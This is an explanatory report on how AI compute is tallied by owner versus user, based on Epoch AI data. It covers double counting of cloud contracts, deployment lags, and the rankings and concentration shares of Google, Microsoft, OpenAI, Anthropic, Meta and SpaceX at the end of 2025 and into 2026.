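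Epoch AI also provides a filter called "Include in Standard Analysis", which leaves out possible duplicates and doubtful clusters but can still include decommissioned clusters and earlier phases. Including them suits the database's original purpose of studying trends over time, but it means the filter alone doesn't give a current total. Outsiders also can't check the anonymized Chinese records very well for duplicates, because Epoch AI rounds their numbers to one significant figure.

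Contracts are easier to count twice because both sides announce them. For example, the $120.5 billion figure for Anthropic's Colossus agreements probably replaces the $45 billion figure, though the two could be mistaken for separate deals. Similarly, OpenAI's $6.5 billion order with CoreWeave from September 2025 is presumably part of the $22 billion that OpenAI committed to CoreWeave that year.

Two customers' contracts can cover the same chips. CoreWeave had $98.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of March 2026. That figure excludes an estimate for capacity that is already committed to customers but that CoreWeave has the right to resell. If CoreWeave resells some of that capacity, a tracker who adds up the announced contracts will count the same chips once for each customer.

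Uncertain overlap between deals can make a large difference to totals, as with Meta's cloud contracts. Meta disclosed that it signed $40 billion of these contracts in October 2025. News reports had already described deals worth $14.2 billion with CoreWeave, $10 billion with Google and about $20 billion with Oracle. Meta also had a $3 billion deal with Nebius. Epoch AI can't tell how many of these deals are part of the $40 billion. It thinks the CoreWeave and Oracle deals are more likely to be included than the Google deal, which was reportedly signed in August.

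However, CoreWeave dates Meta's order to September. If the $40 billion covers only contracts signed in October, it excludes that order. The table shows the total under four assumptions. The last column assumes that every contract runs for six years and that Meta pays $1.34 per H100e-hour, the median price in Epoch AI's model.

| Reported deals included in the $40 billion | Total without double counting | Compute once fully running |
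|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, Google and Oracle | $47 billion | 670,000 H100e |
| CoreWeave and Oracle | $53 billion | 750,000 H100e |
| Oracle only | $67 billion | 950,000 H100e |
| None | $87 billion | 1.24 million H100e |

The first row doesn't fit exactly, because those three deals total $44 billion. Meta's other disclosures don't settle the question. Epoch AI notes that Meta's non-cancelable commitments were $30 billion for 2026, falling to about $20 billion a year by 2029, and the cloud contracts would cost less than $15 billion a year even with no overlap. A cautious tracker would use $47 billion as a minimum and list the rest as possible. None of these figures belongs in a count for the end of 2025, when little or none of the capacity was running.

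### Sold chips and running chips

A lab's share of the world's compute depends on which world total is used, and Epoch AI gives three for the end of 2025.

| World total | What it counts | OpenAI's 1.74 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million H100e | All chips sold | 9% |
| 16 million H100e | Chips operating, with a one-quarter lag | 11% |
| 12 million H100e | Chips operating, with a two-quarter lag | 15% |

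The 9 percent figure is misleading because it divides chips that were running by a total that includes chips not yet running. The 15 percent figure has a less obvious problem, which is that it relies on an estimate of 1.74 million that assumes a lag of about one quarter. A two-quarter lag would lower that estimate by about 17 percent to 1.44 million, or 12 percent of 12 million. But OpenAI's share barely depends on the lag if the tracker uses the same lag for both numbers.

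Epoch AI's conclusion that the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's compute holds for both lags. Their combined 6.1 million H100e is 38 percent of the 16 million world total. A two-quarter lag lowers the world total to 12 million, but the labs' total needs the same correction because the lag also reduces the operating fleets of Google and Meta. The labs' corrected total is about 5.2 million, or 44 percent of the world's compute, whereas the uncorrected total would be 51 percent.

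For an owner count, the opposite mismatch is more likely. Google's 4.98 million H100e is 25 percent of all chips sold, but dividing it by the 16 million in operation would give 31 percent.

Even a correct average lag can give the wrong operating total. Epoch AI describes an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year in storage and the rest start running almost immediately. If sales tripled the world's stock to 20 million H100e in a year, applying a uniform one-year lag would give an operating total of 6.7 million. The real total would be 11.1 million, because a third of the chips sold that year would already be running.

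The 20 million also combines sales with estimates of chips already running. Epoch AI estimates the chips at Colossus from operating data center capacity, and it isn't sure whether its figures for Trainium and Huawei chips describe chips sold or chips deployed. Applying a lag to chips that are already running would wrongly subtract them from the operating total.

### Chips missing from both lists

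A tracker who avoids all this double counting can still leave chips out. Epoch AI puts CoreWeave's chips under "Other" in the owners dataset, and the users dataset includes only the CoreWeave chips that the five labs use. Anyone who reads only the named rows of both datasets will miss the chips that CoreWeave rents to everyone else.

That could be a lot of compute. CoreWeave had an estimated 760,000 H100e at the end of 2025, more than the 554,000 at Colossus, although SpaceX's lab has a row in both datasets. The CoreWeave estimate assumes that "active power" means IT power. By the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had more than 1.5 gigawatts of active power, according to its *Q2 26 Earnings Infographic* (2026). Other neoclouds include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and Epoch AI says there are at least dozens more.

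Subtracting the totals for the five hyperscalers, xAI and China from the 20 million H100e sold leaves roughly 4 million for "Other". Besides neoclouds, this includes businesses that buy their own chips, research organizations such as the US national laboratories, and "sovereign AI" projects backed by foreign governments. Sovereign projects made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of them, so Epoch AI warns that they overlap with the neoclouds. Giving each group its own row would therefore count some chips twice.

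Smuggled chips are easy to miss too. Epoch AI has an estimate of Nvidia chips smuggled into China, but its chart shows them only if the reader turns on a separate setting.

Counted by user, about 9.9 million operating H100e were outside the five labs at the end of 2025. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown, but suggests that the users include smaller language model developers, companies running open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), and groups working on AI for video, biology, robotics and recommendations. Few of the neoclouds' chips are likely to be unrented. At CoreWeave, for example, customers with committed contracts provided 98 percent of revenue in early 2026.

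A tracker can't count a neocloud's whole fleet under "everyone else". OpenAI, for example, rents some of CoreWeave's chips directly and may use others through Microsoft, and those chips should already be in OpenAI's column. Until CoreWeave or its customers disclose more, a tracker can give the size of CoreWeave's fleet but has to leave most of the cells in its row blank.

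## How the choice changes the ranking of companies

Google had the most AI compute at the end of 2025 if trackers credit each chip to its owner. If they credit each chip to the lab that uses it, OpenAI probably had the most, even though it owned almost no chips. The table shows both rankings in H100 equivalents (H100e).

| Company (and its lab) | Chips owned | Owner rank | Chips the lab used | User rank |
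|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Google DeepMind) | 4.98 million | 1 | 1.58 million | 2 |
| Microsoft | about 3.5 million | 2 | No estimate | – |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 3 | No estimate | – |
| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | 2.31 million | 4 | 1.00 million | 4 |
| Oracle | about 1 million | 5 | Not covered | – |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 6 | Not covered | – |
| SpaceX (SpaceXAI) | 0.55 million | 7 | 0.62 million | 5 |
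| OpenAI | Near zero | – | 1.74 million | 1 |
| Anthropic | Near zero | – | 1.19 million | 3 |

The figures for chips owned cover all the chips vendors had sold, including those not yet running, while the figures for chips used cover only chips in operation. For example, CoreWeave's 852,000 H100e includes chips it had bought but not installed, and about 781,000 were running. SpaceX is an exception, because Epoch AI bases SpaceX's figure for chips owned mainly on data centers already running. Chinese companies together owned about as much computing power as Oracle, but the dataset counts them only as a group.

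Epoch AI presents the owners' totals in an interactive explorer. The rounded figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which reported on the explorer four days after its release. The article makes at least one error, attributing roughly half of Amazon's compute to AMD chips, though Epoch AI knows of no major AMD purchases by Amazon. But together with Google's and Meta's totals, its figures add up to about 14.3 million of the 20 million H100e sold, which matches the 71 percent share that Epoch AI gives for the five companies.

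### Why companies move between the lists

Google's figure falls by 3.4 million H100e from one list to the other, and only part of that drop comes from counting chips by user instead of owner. About 1.56 million H100e of its chips, nearly half of the drop, weren't running yet. The other 1.84 million were running, but for cloud customers or for Google products outside DeepMind's total.

Meta's drop has a similar explanation. About 590,000 of its H100e weren't running, and about 830,000 were used for other work, mostly choosing which posts and ads to show. Its lab also rented roughly 90,000 from other companies, which offset a little of the drop.

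Comparing the chips one company has bought with those another has in operation can make the first appear ahead when the two are about level. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented. Meta had bought 2.31 million H100e, compared with OpenAI's 1.74 million, but had only 1.72 million in operation. If Microsoft and Amazon had 70 to 75 percent of their chips running, as Google and Meta did, they had roughly 2.5 million and 1.8 million H100e in operation, respectively. In that case, OpenAI was using about as much compute as either Amazon or Meta owned and had running.

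OpenAI and Anthropic rise from the bottom of the table because they rent nearly everything they use. SpaceXAI's total barely changes, since its parent company rented nothing out until 2026. It moves from seventh to fifth only because four of the companies ahead of it are not listed among the users.

Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle drop out of the ranking because the users dataset covers only five labs. Their chips are still counted, but under the labs that use them. Amazon's Trainium2 chips, for example, account for about 540,000 H100e of Anthropic's total. Oracle would probably rank low in any list of users because it mainly uses its AI chips to provide cloud computing. Microsoft and Amazon could rank much higher, but nobody has published an estimate for their in-house labs.

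OpenAI's first place also depends on ranking labs instead of whole companies. With Epoch AI's medians, ranking companies by all the compute they run for their own purposes puts Google first, at about 2.3 million H100e, and Meta level with OpenAI. That ranking should also include Microsoft and Amazon, and either could be near the top.

The ranking of owners also changes if a tally leaves out some kinds of chip. Google had about 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia chips and Meta 1.84 million, so Google falls behind Meta in a count of Nvidia chips alone. The cluster charts in Air Street Press's Compute Index count only Nvidia chips. Their rule of assigning chips to the owner or operator, and not counting them again for tenants, is sound, but the charts can't show that Google is the largest owner of AI compute because they leave out other chips.

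### Grouping a lab with its cloud partner

Some rankings use a third convention and combine a lab with the cloud company that supplies it. A chart on Voronoi, a site for data graphics, applied it to Epoch AI's owner estimates for mid-2024. It listed Google at 1.24 million H100e, "Microsoft (including OpenAI)" at 660,000, Meta at 400,000 and Amazon at 290,000.

The underlying data covers only chips that each company owned. Microsoft's total was still correct with OpenAI's name added to its bar, because OpenAI rented its compute from Microsoft at the time and the total already included the chips Microsoft owned. But the chart labeled only this partnership. Anthropic was renting from Amazon and Google, and its name appears on neither company's bar. Microsoft also rented some compute from Oracle and smaller cloud companies. If any of those chips ran OpenAI's work, the label "including OpenAI"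 was already not quite accurate, because Microsoft's total left them out.

(The chart's text has a separate problem. It says that 320,000 of Google's H100e were TPUs, which would leave 920,000 H100e of Nvidia chips, or about 31 percent of everything Nvidia had sold. Epoch AI's highest range for any one customer's share ended at 25 percent. The 320,000 was probably Google's Nvidia chips, and the TPUs were the larger part.)

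By the end of 2025, the label was no longer accurate, because OpenAI's compute came mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Microsoft's owned total left out a substantial part of it. Oracle owned 255,000 H100e at Abilene alone. Adding all of OpenAI's compute to Microsoft's is no better, because it double-counts the chips that OpenAI rented from Microsoft. The resulting 5.2 million H100e would move the pair past Google into first place, but only because of the double counting.

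The correct formula for a group is:

group's compute = chips the cloud company owns + chips the lab rents from anyone else

Nobody has published how much each lab rents from each supplier, so the formula gives only a range. The table shows that range for chips in operation at the end of 2025, assuming that Microsoft had 2.5 million H100e running and Amazon had 1.8 million.

| Group | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total |
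|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic | 4.0 million | 4.6 million |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 2.8 million | 4.2 million |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 1.8 million | 2.5 million |

The lowest totals assume that the lab rented as much as it could have from its partner, which for OpenAI means everything except Abilene. The highest totals for Google's and Microsoft's groups assume that the lab rented nothing from its partner. That is certainly false, so the true figures are lower. Google's group was therefore probably the largest, but it combines DeepMind with one of DeepMind's main competitors, so it's hard to see what this total would be useful for.

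Anthropic also appears in two groups because it uses Google's TPUs as well as more than half a million H100e of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Listing it under only one company would leave out the chips it uses from the other.

The problem has since become worse. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic added CoreWeave and SpaceX as suppliers, and Meta has contracts with CoreWeave, Google and Oracle. Grouping every lab with every company it rents from would now produce a single group containing all five labs, all five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX. Grouping suits a lab with one main supplier, as OpenAI had in mid-2024, but for any other lab it's better to list the suppliers.

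### How concentrated compute is under each rule

Epoch AI has given two figures for the five hyperscalers' share of the world's compute at the end of 2025: 71 percent and, in its newsletter, about two-thirds. A correction to the data probably explains most of the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the owners dataset had been counting about 1 million H100e of Oracle's chips a second time under "Other", which inflated the world total. The fix came on April 15, 2026:

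14.3 million ÷ 21 million ≈ 68 percent before the correction

14.3 million ÷ 20 million ≈ 71 percent after it

The press coverage fits this explanation. Five days before the fix, Network World put the hyperscalers' share at more than 60 percent, while Epoch AI's announcement of the dataset now puts it at over 70 percent. The 71 percent figure is the one to cite.

Compute looks much less concentrated when it is counted by user rather than by owner. The next table compares the shares held by the top companies or labs in each list. Owners' shares are out of 20 million H100e sold worldwide, and users' shares are out of 16 million in operation.

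| What the tally ranks | Largest | Two largest | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers, by chips owned | 25% | 42% | 71% |
| Labs, by chips used | 11% | 21% | 38% |
| The labs' whole companies, by chips used | 14% | 26% | 48% |

The third row counts all of Google's and Meta's own uses of compute, along with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. The five largest users could together have more than 48 percent, because Microsoft or Amazon may use more compute for its own products than SpaceXAI does. The labs' share stays below half even with a longer deployment lag.

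Hyperscalers own far more chips than the labs use because they also rent them to thousands of smaller customers and use them to run their own products. The five hyperscalers own about 60 percent of Nvidia's chips, but their overall share is 71 percent because Google and Amazon own all of the custom TPUs and Trainium chips. Counting only Nvidia's chips would understate concentration by about 11 percentage points.

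The labs' share may not stay below the owners' share for long. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. They would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five years. The two labs would then use a larger share of the world's compute than five hyperscalers own today. But once they use most of the supply, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry grows that fast. Epoch AI estimates that this would require annual investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

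### Which positions are firm

The labs' figures are medians of wide ranges. Epoch AI's 90 percent range is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e for OpenAI and 1.01 to 2.55 million for DeepMind. Most of the labs' ranges overlap, but the order of some labs is still more likely right than wrong. The table gives a rough chance that each pair is in the right order.

| Published order | Do the ranges overlap? | Chance the order is right |
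|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ahead of DeepMind | Yes | about 60% |
| OpenAI ahead of Anthropic | Yes | about 90% |
| OpenAI ahead of Meta's lab | Yes | about 95% |
| DeepMind ahead of Anthropic | Yes | about 80% |
| Anthropic ahead of Meta's lab | Yes | about 70% |
| Meta's lab ahead of SpaceXAI | Yes | over 90% |
| Anthropic ahead of SpaceXAI | No | over 99% |

These percentages come from fitting a lognormal curve to each published range and assuming that errors in the estimates for different labs are independent. They aren't Epoch AI's own figures. The chance that all five labs are in the right order is much lower than most of these percentages, because every pair has to be in the right order.

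On this evidence, OpenAI is only slightly more likely than not to be ahead of DeepMind. The median estimates for the end of 2024 put DeepMind slightly ahead, but that lead was no more certain, so the estimates don't establish that OpenAI overtook DeepMind in 2025. Anthropic's move past Meta's lab is also uncertain. SpaceXAI's fifth place is fairly certain whichever of its two published totals is used.

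Epoch AI writes that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI", although the ranges for the two companies overlap between 1.25 and 1.72 million H100e. This is not necessarily inconsistent, because the errors in two estimates can be related.

The FAQ for the owners dataset makes this point about Nvidia chips. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 11 and 15 million H100e, and that one company bought 20 percent of them and another 16 percent. The larger buyer has 2.2 to 3.0 million and the smaller 1.8 to 2.4 million. These ranges overlap only because Nvidia's total sales are uncertain. That uncertainty doesn't affect the order, since the larger buyer has 25 percent more at every possible total.

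The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic both start from power figures that OpenAI provided, 1.9 gigawatts for itself and 1.4 for Anthropic. If OpenAI meant facility power in both cases, both totals are too high, but OpenAI is still ahead. If the errors in the two totals have a moderate correlation of 0.5, the chance that OpenAI was ahead rises from about 92 to 97 percent. Epoch AI also cites separate evidence, including that OpenAI had raised about 50 percent more money by 2025. However, OpenAI had a motive to understate Anthropic's power, and that error would affect only Anthropic's total. It seems right to say that Anthropic was "almost certainly" behind, but less certain that it was "well behind". Treating hosted inference the same way for both labs wouldn't reverse the order.

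Errors in two companies' estimates can also be linked, which can make their ranking less certain. DeepMind and Anthropic both use Google's TPUs. If Anthropic rented more of them than Epoch AI assumes, the estimate of Anthropic's total might be too low, while the estimate of DeepMind's share of Google's fleet would probably be too high. Both errors would overstate DeepMind's lead, so the true chance that DeepMind was ahead is probably a little below 80 percent.

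Google ranks first among owners even at the bottom of its range, 4.25 million H100e, which is well above Microsoft's total of about 3.5 million. It would also stay first if its TPU fleet were at the low end of the estimates. Third and fourth place are much closer, since Amazon's 2.5 million falls inside Meta's range of 1.87 to 2.84 million. Epoch AI names Meta before Amazon in its list of the four largest owners, though it may not have meant the list as a ranking.

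Meta was ahead of Amazon in the mid-2024 data, but that estimate counted only Nvidia chips and TPUs and left out Amazon's Trainium chips. Meta's earlier lead is therefore not good evidence that Amazon has since overtaken it.

### Newer rankings

There doesn't seem to be a newer ranking of companies by operating compute, though more recent tallies measure other things. The users dataset runs to December 2025, and its changelog lists only the first release.

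Air Street Press's index, updated to July 1, 2026, ranks labs by the power capacity they have contracted for. It lists 26 gigawatts for OpenAI and 6 for Anthropic, a ratio of more than four to one, compared with about 1.4 to one for operating power at the end of 2025. The larger gap reflects long-term plans, including 10 gigawatts of a custom Broadcom chip that hasn't shipped in volume. The index also includes only deals whose size in gigawatts is public, which leaves out much of the Trainium and TPU capacity Anthropic has ordered.

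In November, Epoch AI released a tally of AI compute by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The tally counts chips by where they went, regardless of which company owns or uses them. China's share is about twice the 5 percent that Chinese companies owned in the count for the end of 2025. Smuggled chips may explain much of the gap, since the 5 percent excludes them and Epoch AI estimates that they total between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents.

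The order of the labs may have changed since the end of 2025. Anthropic had an estimated 516,000 H100e at Colossus by June 2026, and its Indiana campus grew by around 200,000 in the first half of the year. If it kept everything it already had, it was using at least 1.9 million H100e by mid-2026, more than the median for OpenAI six months earlier. OpenAI was growing too, so this doesn't show that Anthropic had passed it. In a count by owner, Anthropic would still be near zero, and the compute at Colossus would count toward SpaceX, whose total would rise to 1.4 million.

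The most recent comparison is based on spending. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly, tripling each year. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's $50 billion budget for the year averages $12.5 billion a quarter, so Anthropic was spending about 80 percent as much, compared with 42 percent in 2025. Prices vary too much between contracts to convert this into a ratio of chips. But it is no longer safe to assume that OpenAI will rank above Anthropic at the end of 2026, although that was one of the firmer results for 2025.
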